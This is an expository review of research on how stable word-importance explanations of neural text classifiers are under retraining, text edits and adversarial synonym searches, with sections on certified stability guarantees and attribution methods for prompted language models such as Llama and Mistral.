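*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports what is still the standard experiment on the effect of retraining for text. It covers four pretrained networks, including BERT and RoBERTa, and four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and short biographies to sort by profession. Each classifier adds two new layers on top of a pretrained network. For every network and dataset, the researchers trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the new layers. Each pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the texts.

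They then compared the top quarter of the tokens in each classifier's list, using only texts on which the classifiers agreed. They also compared the first classifier with an "untrained" copy, whose top layers they replaced with random ones. The table gives the Jaccard overlap, averaged over the 16 combinations of network and dataset.

| Explainer | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
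|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (norm) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients (norm) | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 68% means that two lists share about four-fifths of their top words. Overlap varies widely around the averages, from 35% to 82% for integrated gradients. In one example, both classifiers rated a film review of a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. The first classifier's top tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the second's included "heart", "suspense" and the two tokens that make up "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" appeared in both lists.

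Classifiers that agree on labels can still compute different functions, so the paper goes too far when it treats the two classifiers as almost functionally equivalent and counts the differences between their word lists as a failure of the explainers. For example, every favourable review in the earlier dataset contains both "superb" and "brilliant". One training run may produce a classifier that checks only for "superb", and another may produce one that checks only for "brilliant". They agree on every review in the dataset, but a faithful explainer should rank a different word first for each. The paper names this kind of redundancy as a possible cause of the differences. An explainer would be at fault only if two classifiers gave the same output for every possible input, including altered texts, and still got different lists.

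The figures might also understate the effect of retraining all the layers, because both classifiers started from the same pretrained network and training changed at most its last two layers. Some of KernelSHAP's disagreement is probably due to sampling error rather than retraining. It used only slightly more than 2,000 samples per text, and Yang and colleagues found substantial differences between runs on a single classifier at that number.

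The last column of the table is more worrying for the gradient methods, because their lists for a trained classifier resemble those for an untrained copy about as much as they resemble those for another trained classifier. This is probably because the untrained copy keeps the pretrained network, and the gradient norm is large for any token to which that network responds strongly, whatever the top layers do with the response. If so, much of the stability of these lists comes from the shared network and is weak evidence of how the classifier decides. KernelSHAP, which works from the classifier's outputs, clearly distinguishes trained from untrained classifiers.

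*The Attribution Impossibility* also reports a smaller experiment, which retrained DistilBERT from five seeds on 2,000 film-review sentences and ranked tokens by the attention they received. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, but 14.5% of neighbouring pairs of tokens changed order more than 10% of the time. "Not" and "bad" changed order 40% of the time. If that rate counts pairs of classifiers, one classifier that orders the two words differently from the other four is enough to produce it. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Attention weights are also a poor basis for ranking words.

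### Why one ranking cannot suit every model

The main result of *The Attribution Impossibility* is a proof that some disagreement between retrained models is unavoidable. Its authors are three independent researchers, and they published it in May 2026. It concerns rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value, and three properties that such a ranking might have:

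- It is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in a set of equally good ones.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the target score.

The proof assumes that the set contains two models that score a pair of inputs in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores "superb" above "brilliant" and the other does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of the words above the other, say "superb" above "brilliant", and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model has to put "brilliant" above "superb". If the ranking puts "brilliant" higher for both models instead, it is unfaithful to the first. So no ranking can be complete, stable and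 faithful at once.

This follows almost directly from the assumption, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix. The paper also reports a computer check of the proof, which confirms the logic but cannot show that the assumption holds for a given set of classifiers. The paper's more substantial claim is that equally good models must disagree if two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data statistically unchanged. Swapping the roles of the two inputs in any model then produces an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. If the training procedure favours neither input, each order comes up half the time, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

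Few pairs of words are interchangeable in this strict sense. The paper's text experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages sorted by topic. The researchers trained 50 classifiers made of decision trees, whose only inputs were the frequencies of 1,000 words, each weighted by the word's rarity. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.905, but the top word was unstable in 60% of documents and the top three in 91%.

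These percentages may overstate the instability, because they depend on how many models have to differ before a document counts as unstable. If one of 50 is enough, and each model has an independent 2% chance of producing a different top word, about 64% of documents would be unstable. According to the general description of the experiments, each seed also changed the split between training and test data, so the differences come partly from different data and not just from retraining. On the tumour data, fixing the split reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. Without random sampling of rows or columns, the tree models were identical for every seed.

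The text experiment is also not a good illustration of the theorem. Only two pairs of words changed order more than 10% of the time, and the less stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of just 0.37. According to the paper, this is because most words in such data are nearly independent of each other. Word counts leave out word order, so the results provide little evidence about a network that treats "not bad" as a phrase.

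The conflict disappears if the list has to describe only one fixed model, because a faithful ranking of that model's scores exists and doesn't need to match the rankings for other models. This matters for people who are owed a reason for a decision. In a simulation in the same paper, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. But only one model rejected each applicant, and the applicant should get that model's reason. Stability across models matters when someone draws conclusions about the data or the training method, or when a developer compares lists before and after an update.

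### What each remedy gives up

Using more samples is the right fix when the lists differ between runs on the same classifier, but it won't make the lists from two different classifiers match. Halving the random error takes four times as many samples, so the runs take longer. On Yelp, raising the correlation between runs from 0.16 to 0.63 took 40 times as many samples and 35 times as long.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid this computation by training a second BERT network to predict the Shapley values directly from the text. The network takes less than 0.05 seconds per text and always gives the same list for the same text. On Yelp, its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with those from 25 random orders, about what three random orders achieve. On MNLI, the correlation was 0.42, about what two random orders achieve. On deletion tests, the network did better than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but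 worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000.

About 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough to train the second network, but preparing them takes some 255 hours, at 184 seconds each. Some randomness also remains, because networks trained on the same examples from different seeds had a correlation of only about 0.76 with each other. A more serious problem is that the second network never runs the classifier on the text it explains, so the list may miss a rare word that the classifier reacts to but that the training examples did not cover. Yang and colleagues suggest correcting the predicted scores with a few random orders. On Yelp, five orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.71, while five orders without the second network reached 0.69.

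A user can rerun the explainer or retrain the classifier several times and report two words as tied unless one ranks above the other in nearly every run. The resulting list leaves out only the orderings that were unreliable. A group of words can also be reliable when the order within it is not. On one of Conti and colleagues' datasets, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest for about 60% of the inputs, while its top four were for only about 30%. In such a case, showing six features as a set is better than showing four in order.

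Averaging over retrained models reduces variation that taking more samples does not. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends training about 25 models and averaging each input's absolute SHAP values across them. It compares this with other approaches on artificial data with groups of correlated inputs. The table gives the flip rate for pairs of inputs within a group, at a correlation of 0.7.

| Approach | Flip rate | Pairs put in order |
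|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.4% | all |
| Averaging resampled scores from one model | 16.1% | all |
| Averaging over 25 models | 3.1% | all |
| Ordering only pairs with clearly different scores | 0.8% | about 55% |

Resampling one model's scores barely helps because it reduces only sampling error. The last approach has the lowest flip rate but leaves nearly half of the pairs tied.

Twenty-five models are not always enough. The paper estimates that a flip rate of 5% requires

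M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the average difference between two inputs' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. For the least stable pair in the tumour data this gives about 120. The paper reports that the pair's flip rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25 and to zero with 50. But the researchers had trained only 50 models in total, so an average over 50 always used the same ones and could not have changed.

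Averaging over classifiers can still rank one word above another by chance. If 13 of 25 classifiers rely on "superb" and 12 on "brilliant", the average puts "superb" slightly ahead. The paper therefore adds a test that divides the average difference between two words by its standard error and treats the words as tied if the result is between -1.96 and 1.96. In this example the result is about 0.2, so the words are tied.

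Averaging requires extra training and gives up faithfulness to any one classifier. If the deployed classifier relies only on "superb", the averaged list still gives "brilliant" nearly equal importance, although deleting "brilliant" would not change the classifier's output. The class lists that Rönnqvist and colleagues built from 100 training runs have the same drawback, as does averaging over noisy copies of a network.

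A developer can remove the mismatch by deploying all 25 classifiers together and using their average logit as the target score. Shapley values and integrated gradients of an averaged model equal the averages of the individual models' signed scores, so the averaged list describes the system that makes the decisions. Each decision takes 25 times as much computation.

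## Stability when the text is edited

Reruns and retraining leave the text alone, but in practice the text varies too. People make typos, pick different synonyms and reorder their phrases. If a review gets the same label whether its author wrote "film" or "movie", a reader will expect the same words at the top of both lists. A test of this has four steps:

1. Choose edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
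2. Run the classifier on the original and the edited text, and keep only the pairs with the same predicted class. If the prediction changes, the list should usually change too.
3. Align the words, so that each word in the original is matched with the same word, or its replacement, in the edited text.
4. Rank the words of both texts and compare the lists, using an overlap measure or the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose top word changes.

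Replacing "film" with "movie" in the film review leaves the score at 3 and the leave-one-out list unchanged. Adding "new", as in "The new film is not bad and the acting is superb", doesn't change the list either, but it makes "not" the fifth word of the sentence instead of the fourth. Software that skips the third step and compares positions would wrongly record a new top word.

### Flip rates under everyday edits

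In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. They took 200 texts each from SST-2 (film-review sentences), AG News (news items) and IMDB (full film reviews). They edited the texts in six ways: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, replacing words with synonyms, and translating the text into German and back. Each edit except the translation affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words.

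Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on six models, for a total of 64,800 cases. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read the whole text at once and pass the result to a classification layer. The other four, two sizes each of Llama and Qwen, are decoders, which predict the next word. They prompted the decoders to name the label and used the probability of that label as the target score. They ranked the words with leave-one-out for every model.

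The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders. It depended heavily on the kind of edit.

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms, or translation and back | about 0.03 | about 0.02 |

Restricting the comparison to pairs with the same prediction hardly changed the averages (0.471 for BERT and 0.075 to 0.133 for the decoders). Zhang and colleagues conclude that organisations with audit duties should prefer decoders, although a decoder explanation costs 64 to 636 times as much as one from BERT.

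### What those flip rates count

The edits most likely to keep the meaning had almost no effect on either kind of model. Nearly all of the difference comes from edits that damage the text. Deleting 20% of the characters misspells about two-thirds of five-letter words, far more than routine typos would. Deleting words can remove the top word itself, and then no list for the edited text can put it first. But this happens in only about 12% of cases at the three strengths used, so it can't explain a flip rate of 0.834.

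Position could explain it. The published formula compares the position of the top word in the two texts, so deleting any earlier word counts as a flip. Suppose a perfectly steady classifier keeps the same top word whenever that word survives, and that the word is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. The formula then gives these flip rates:

| Length of text | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | Average |
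|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 40 words | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 240 words | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

These lengths are roughly typical of the three datasets, and the overall average is 0.82, close to the encoders' 0.834. So if the software implemented the formula, the encoders' result under word deletion is about what a perfectly stable ranking would produce.

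The decoders' rate of 0.198 then needs an explanation, because the same formula applies to them. One possible explanation is that several words tie for first place, in which case Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. If a large model is so confident that removing any single word leaves the label's recorded probability at 1, every word scores zero and the first word is ranked top in both texts. The pair counts as stable although the list contains no information, and keeping only pairs with the same prediction doesn't remove such cases. The other possibility is that the software matched words rather than positions, as the paper's prose description suggests. In that case the encoders' lists did change a great deal.

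The encoders' labels are also surprisingly stable. To three decimal places, RoBERTa kept its prediction in all of its 10,800 cases, including those that had lost a fifth of their words, and BERT did the same on the film-review sentences. The decoders changed their predictions in 2% to 4% of cases on average. A classifier that gives every text the same label would also never change its prediction, and its top words would be mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues don't report the encoders' accuracy on these datasets or how they trained them, so the encoders may have been giving every text the same label.

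The low flip rates for synonyms and translation are also hard to interpret, because the paper does not report how much these edits altered the texts. Translating a sentence into German and back often adds, drops or replaces a word, which should shift some positions, so a flip rate of 0.03 suggests that many texts came back almost unchanged.

Even if these doubts were settled, the comparison would not show that decoders are more stable because of their design. The smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Size seems to matter among the decoders, since the flip rate was 0.149 for the two smallest and 0.083 for the largest. Separating the effects of size and design would require testing small decoders or large encoders. For now, the study is a good reason to test one's own classifier, using aligned words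 and counting ties, but not enough reason to replace it.

### Searching for the worst edit

Random edits show how much a ranking usually changes. A worst-case test searches for the edit that changes the ranking most while leaving the prediction the same. This test is useful when someone might word a text to control its explanation, and it also gives an idea of how much an unlucky wording could change the ranking.

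In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) introduced TextExplanationFooler, a search that replaces a limited share of the words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, chosen to change the attribution scores as much as possible. They tested it against gradients, integrated gradients and attention on six types of network and five datasets. In every combination, the search lowered the correlation between the old and new scores more than random synonyms did. In one film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" left the probability at 0.99, but the correlation between the scores fell below 0.2. Edits found for one network and explainer also worked on others, though less well.

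Some of these edits make the wording odd. In the IMDB reviews, "movie" most often became "cinematographic" and "bad" "wicked". In news items, "oil" most often became "tar". A classifier may process such wording differently, and the ranking should then reflect that.

The successor, TransformerExplanationAttack or TEA, addresses this problem. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, take replacements from a masked language model, so that they fit the context. They also score a result by a ratio,

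k = (change in the attribution scores) / (change in the text)

so a large change in the ranking counts for more if the edit is small. A higher k means a less stable explanation. Where the older search turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key", TEA turned it into "hit the delete key". The more natural edit also did more damage, with a correlation of −0.05 between the old and new scores against 0.6.

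Ivankay and colleagues measured the change in the text in two ways. When they used sentence similarity, TEA's estimates of k were 30% to 50% higher than the older search's for most combinations of network and explainer. When they used how much less likely the edited text was under a language model, TEA's estimates were 50% to 150% higher for most combinations. Tests with the older search had therefore understated how unstable rankings can be.

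However, a word that fits the context can still change the meaning. In a headline about an American football team's winning run, TEA replaced "the streak" with "the steelers", the opposing team. The similarity measure still gave the pair 0.97 out of 1. The ratio k is also very sensitive to similarity when the texts are close. For example, raising the similarity from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles k.

Two other searches allow a comparison of explainers. In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced one to three words in 500 correctly classified texts with words that share the same basic units of meaning in a lexical database. They required only that the predicted label stay the same. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) replaced up to four words with synonyms but also limited how far the predicted probability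 could move. For BERT classifiers on film-review sentences, the table gives the average Spearman correlation between the original ranking and the most different ranking each search found.

| Explainer | Yang and colleagues, one word | Yin and colleagues, up to four words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | – | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.60 |
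| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Random ranking | – | −0.34 |

Changing a single word could reorder much of a list. On average, only 2.8 of the top five words stayed in the top five with gradient times input, and 3.9 did with LIME. The explainers differed much less on an LSTM, where the correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.81.

The two studies agree on the order of integrated gradients, leave-one-out and gradient times input, but they disagree sharply about LIME. Sampling error probably explains much of this. Yin and colleagues ran LIME with between 100 and 800 altered copies per text, far fewer than its default of 5,000, so its rankings would have varied between runs even on unedited text. A search that keeps the most different ranking also favors large sampling errors. For example, two random rankings have an average correlation of 0, but choosing the worst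 of many lowers it to −0.34. On Yelp reviews, which are about six times as long as the film-review sentences, LIME's correlation was 0.002. Anyone running such a search on LIME should first measure how much its rankings change when the text stays the same.

Yang and colleagues conclude that explainers that remove words are more stable than those that use gradients. Their results don't support this, since integrated gradients came second, ahead of leave-one-out.

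They also checked whether their edits kept the meaning by asking four postgraduates to rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 3. The average rating for BERT on film-review sentences was about 2.7 after one replacement and 2.2 after three, so only the one-word replacements can reasonably count as harmless edits. The correlation also depends on how the word to replace is chosen. When they chose it at random but still picked the most damaging substitute, the correlation for leave-one-out rose from 0.64 to 0.76.

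The gradient norm is the most stable explainer in the table, but it did not do best on deletion. When Yin and colleagues removed the top-ranked words, the probability fell by an average of 0.37 with the gradient's ranking and 0.56 with LIME's. The retraining experiments suggested that the gradient norm depends only weakly on the classifier's top layers, which may partly explain its stability.

### When the ranking ought to change

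Researchers usually conclude from these searches that explainers are fragile. Ivankay and colleagues rely on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that similar inputs with the same prediction should have similar explanations. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reject that assumption for neural networks. A network can give the same label to two texts that mean the same to a person, but reach that label through different computations. A faithful explainer would then produce different word rankings for the two texts, and the test would wrongly penalize it.

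They point out that when two texts get the same label, this is very weak evidence that the classifier used the same reasoning for both. In a task with two classes, a classifier that picked labels at random would give both texts the same label half the time. Small edits can also completely change a network's prediction, so they can probably change the reasoning behind a prediction that stays the same.

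To show that this happens, Ju and colleagues trained a two-part model whose reasoning can be observed without an explainer. The first part selects about 20% of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. If the selection changes, the second part is working from different evidence. They then searched for substitutions that changed the selection as much as possible but kept the label, counting a synonym as the same word as the one it replaced. After edits to 10% of the words, 31.8% of the film-review sentences had a version in which the model selected none of the same words. After edits to 20%, 50.5% did.

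This proves that the objection is more than theoretical, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary classifiers. A model that must select a fifth of a short sentence can select only about four words, so a tiny change in how it scores words can replace one with another. An ordinary classifier uses all the words and can gradually change how much it relies on each. The figures also come from a search for the worst case.

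Leave-one-out results provide some evidence about ordinary classifiers, because any change in the ranking between two aligned texts comes from the classifier. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the correlation between leave-one-out rankings before and after editing was between 0.60 and 0.66 on all three datasets, even though the predicted probability was supposed to stay within 0.1 of its original value. Some of the difference between the rankings is trivial, because many words have scores close to zero and can swap places after a tiny change. The rest is a real change in how BERT used the words. Likewise, apart from the effects of ties and misaligned positions, the flip rates that Zhang and colleagues measured reflect how steadily a classifier responds to missing words, not how reliable the explainer is.

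### Telling an unstable explainer from a changed decision

The toy classifiers show that a control has to detect when an edit changes how a classifier computes its score, even if the predicted class stays the same. Suppose an edit changes "not bad" to "not poor" in the film review, and the formula has no term for "poor". The score falls from 3 to 1, which is still positive, and the leave-one-out scores are now 2 for "superb" and −1 for "not". The top word correctly changes from "not" to "superb", because the classifier no longer detects the negation.

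Checking only the label would miss this. Yin and colleagues limit the change in the output to 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for an LSTM, which would rule out this drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.73. Their limit is a better control than the label alone, although two of the BERT examples they print exceed it, with changes of 0.12 and 0.15. It also doesn't guarantee that an edit is harmless. Their printed examples replace "billion" with "trillion" and "general motors" with "comprehensive motors", which the classifier could reasonably treat as different evidence.

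A faithful word ranking can also change when an edit leaves the classifier's output the same. In the redundancy example, either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough for the full score. If an edit replaces "brilliant" with "dazzling", which isn't in the classifier's vocabulary, the score stays at 1. But the leave-one-out score of "superb" rises from 0 to 1, because no other word now supports the prediction. The new ranking is faithful, and limiting how much the output may change would not reveal that.

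To detect such a case, the tester has to compare how the classifier responds to the same removals in both texts:

1. Run the explainer again on the unedited text, to see how much its list changes without any edit.
2. Keep only pairs in which the target score barely moves.
3. Remove the same aligned words from both texts, one at a time and in small groups, and compare the falls in the target score.
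4. If the falls match but the lists differ by more than they do between reruns, the explainer is probably at fault. If the falls differ in the way that the new list indicates, the change in the list is faithful.

The small groups are necessary because words can be redundant with each other. In the example, removing "superb" and its partner together lowers the score by 1 in both texts, while removing "superb" alone lowers it only in the edited one. The comparison also has to match what the explainer measures, so for a gradient explainer the third step should use small changes in the embeddings instead of removals.

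Yin and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to tell whether the model or the explainer causes a low stability score. The correlations in the earlier table therefore show how far each explainer's ranking can move, but not how much of that movement is error.

Ju and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is to run the test on a classifier made more robust to small edits, for example by training it on adversarial texts. That makes hidden changes in reasoning less likely, but it tests the explainer on a different classifier from the one in use. The other is to leave out texts on which the classifier has low confidence, since its reasoning there is more likely to be erratic. This seems sensible for borderline texts, but the reasoning can also change on texts where confidence is high. A classifier is often most confident when several words each support the same prediction,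 and editing one of them can make it rely more on the others without affecting the prediction.

### Guarantees about the selected words

Tests of this kind can find instability but cannot rule it out, because an untried edit might change the explanation more. Other researchers look for proofs of stability. They treat an explanation as a set of selected words, such as the top k, and call it stable if the classifier's prediction on those words alone stays the same when some of the other words are added back.

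This is the strict form of sufficiency from the first section. In the film review, the pair "superb" and "not" passes, while "superb" alone fails because adding "bad" produces a tie.

A long text has too many possible additions to check them all. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) proves weaker versions of the property for classifiers whose output can change only slowly as words are masked or restored. Ordinary networks have no such limit, so the paper smooths the classifier by random masking.

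A simple version shows why this works. Suppose the smoothed classifier keeps each available word with probability λ, masks the rest, and averages the class probabilities over all the random maskings. Adding a word back can matter only in the share λ of maskings that keep it, so it changes each average probability by at most λ. If p₁ is the average probability of the predicted class and p₂ that of the runner-up, the prediction can't change as long as the number of added words r satisfies

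r < (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 0.25, the guarantee covers one added word. With λ = 0.05 it would cover seven, but the classifier would receive on average only one word of a 20-word sentence, which would make a probability of 0.9 hard to reach. As with SmoothGrad, the result applies to the smoothed model, not the original.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that such methods smooth the classifier heavily and often give conservative guarantees. They propose soft stability, which measures how likely the prediction is to stay the same. For the film review, adding one of the other nine words at random to "superb" keeps the verdict positive in 8 of 9 cases, or 89%. Adding two keeps it positive in 29 of 36 cases, or 81%. These figures show that "superb" is nearly enough to secure the verdict, whereas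 the strict test records only that it fails.

A tester can estimate such a probability by sampling random additions. By a standard bound, 150 samples are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, whatever the length of the text. This needs no access to the classifier's weights and no smoothing. Jin and colleagues report that mild smoothing can still help, and that it balances accuracy and stability better than the heavier smoothing of earlier methods. The probabilistic version can miss rare failures. If one particular word would reverse the prediction and a text has 200 others, random additions will seldom include that word.

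Both kinds of guarantee cover the prediction, not the ranking of the words. The certificate for "superb" and "not" is the same whichever ranks first, so it doesn't rule out a change in the top word. It also covers only masking and restoring the words of one text, not replacing them with synonyms. Longer selections are easier to certify, and a selection of the whole text always passes because there is nothing left to add. A certificate is therefore most informative for a short list, where it shows that the words left out are unlikely to change the prediction.

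## Word rankings for prompted language models

Unlike most of the classifiers covered so far, a large language model has no layer with one output per class. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes an instruction, adds the text and reads the label from the reply. The earlier explainers and tests still work in principle, but whoever applies them must choose which number to explain and which words to score. The company that runs the model may also hide the numbers that an explainer needs.

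### The probability of a label word

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) instruct Llama and Mistral models to classify a film review with the single word "Positive" or "Negative". The target score is the logit or probability of that label word. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it.

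The label words share the total probability with the rest of the vocabulary, which can distort leave-one-out scores. Suppose "Positive" gets 0.60, "Negative" gets 0.05, and other openings such as "The" get the remaining 0.35. If deleting a word from the review makes a full-sentence answer more likely and halves both label probabilities, that word gets a score of 0.30, although the balance between the labels has not changed. With the log-odds of the two labels as the target score, the word gets 0, because log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 both before and after the deletion.

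Log-odds also help when the model is very confident. If deleting a word lowers the log-odds from 20 to 17, the probability falls by only 0.00000004, which most software would round to zero. Words whose effects round to zero are tied in the ranking, and these ties may be one reason Llama and Qwen have low flip rates under small edits.

Gradient and attention methods also score the words of the instruction, so "positive" in the instruction may well outrank "superb" in the review. The reply does depend on "positive", but that word's score gives no information about this review. It is usually better to hold the instruction fixed and rank only the review's words. With integrated gradients, the baseline should then blank out the review and keep the instruction, so that the scores add up to the effect of the review. A "top 10%" should also count only the review's words, because a long instruction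 could otherwise fill the list.

### Long inputs and hidden numbers

Removing words one at a time (leave-one-out) is slow on these models because a longer text needs more calls and each call takes longer. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Huang and Chan measured 0.63 seconds per text for the plain gradient and 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients with 16 steps. Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time, took 45.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out may take too much computation to run on every prediction, and recommend it for checks before deployment and for selected audits.

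Gradients require the model's weights, which commercial services normally don't release. Probabilities can be unavailable too. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that probabilities are easy to obtain when a model runs locally, as opposed to through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Their attribution score is the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability given the full prompt and its average probability when any token could fill one position. The method is close to input marginalization, with the language model supplying its own substitutes, so it probably has the same weakness with words that are easy to guess.

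If the service returns only text, a tester can request many replies with random sampling switched on and count the labels. If the model has the film classifier's probabilities, 0.95 for the full review and 0.73 without "superb", 20 replies to each version estimate the fall of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.11. A hundred replies to each version reduce the error to 0.05, but ranking the words of a ten-word review takes 1,100 calls.

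*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends this idea to free-form answers. Its method swaps a token for one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and collects many answers to both prompts. It then compares the similarity between the two sets of answers with the similarity among the original answers, to test whether the swap changed the answers more than chance would. This gives a sensitivity score with a p-value. Unlike deletion, the method doesn't measure the effect of removing the token. If the neighbours of "superb" are words like "excellent", swapping them in should hardly change the verdict, so "superb" would score close to zero however much the model relies on praise.

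### Making every explainer keep the same number of words

Soft sufficiency favours explainers with high average scores because higher scores keep more of the text, as in the earlier film review example. Huang and Chan found this effect in practice with a version that masks whole words instead of separate embedding entries.

The effect was large on film reviews with Llama. Random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better in this version. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089, and Value Zeroing kept 8 and scored 0.032. Random scores also had higher sufficiency than the other established explainers. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

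Their correction raises each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each explainer and text, so that the average over the m words equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

A power above 1 lowers scores between 0 and 1, and a power below 1 raises them, but the order of the words stays the same. The following example uses four words of the film review and two invented explainers, with a target of 0.375, or 1.5 words out of four. The last row gives the film formula's average score when each word stays with the stated probability.

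| | Explainer A | A, α = 2 | Explainer B | B, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| "not" | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| "film" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Words kept, on average | 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| Average score of what remains | 1.38 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

A preserves more of the review's 3 points without the correction, but B preserves more once both keep 1.5 words. A and B rank the four words identically, so the corrected test still depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Anyone who plans to show readers a ranked list without scores also needs an ordinary deletion test.

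The correction also can't increase a score of exactly 0, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. An explainer that gives half the words a score of 0 can therefore keep at most half the words.

Huang and Chan use the same adjusted scores for soft comprehensiveness. They repeat both tests for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random maskings at each, and report the area under the curve. They measure the change across the model's whole next-token distribution, so a shift from "Positive" to "The" counts, as does a masking that makes the model more confident in its original answer.

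### Grad-ELLM on Llama and Mistral

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. It computes the gradient of the label's logit with respect to each attention layer's output at the position where the model is about to produce the label. A token's score in one layer is

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic)

where w_c is the gradient for entry c, v_ic is that entry of the token's value vector, and λᵢ measures how well the token matches what the layer is looking for. Huang and Chan rescale these match values to lie between 0 and 1 instead of using the softmax weights, which spreads the scores over more words. They then add up the scores from several layers. The method takes only 0.32 seconds per review, but it sets negative scores to zero, so its list cannot show evidence against the label.

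The table gives the corrected results for the three classification datasets, and higher is better for all scores. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about passages. ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from a RoBERTa model.

| Model, dataset | Compr., best explainer | Grad-ELLM | Random | Suff., best explainer | Grad-ELLM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | Grad-ELLM, 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.412 | Attention, 0.603 | 0.590 | 0.551 |
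| Llama, SST-2 | Grad-ELLM, 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.312 | Value Zeroing, 0.594 | 0.586 | 0.549 |
| Llama, BoolQ | Grad-ELLM, 2.398 | 2.398 | 1.888 | Gradient, 0.384 | 0.345 | 0.291 |
| Mistral, IMDB | DeepLIFT, 0.497 | 0.436 | 0.420 | Value Zeroing, 0.526 | 0.481 | 0.401 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | ReAGent, 0.458 | 0.431 | 0.466 | Value Zeroing, 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.317 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | Gradient, 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.403 | ReAGent, 0.407 | 0.367 | 0.312 |

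No method is consistently best on sufficiency. Huang and Chan describe Grad-ELLM as the strongest on comprehensiveness because it has the best average for both models over these datasets and two text-generation tasks, but neither lead is robust. For Llama, Grad-ELLM leads only because of BoolQ, where the figures are several times larger than elsewhere. Without BoolQ, attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT would all be ahead. For Mistral, it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517, and on SST-2 random scores beat every explainer.

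Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in tuning. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers that did best on these same measures, while most of the other explainers ran with default settings.

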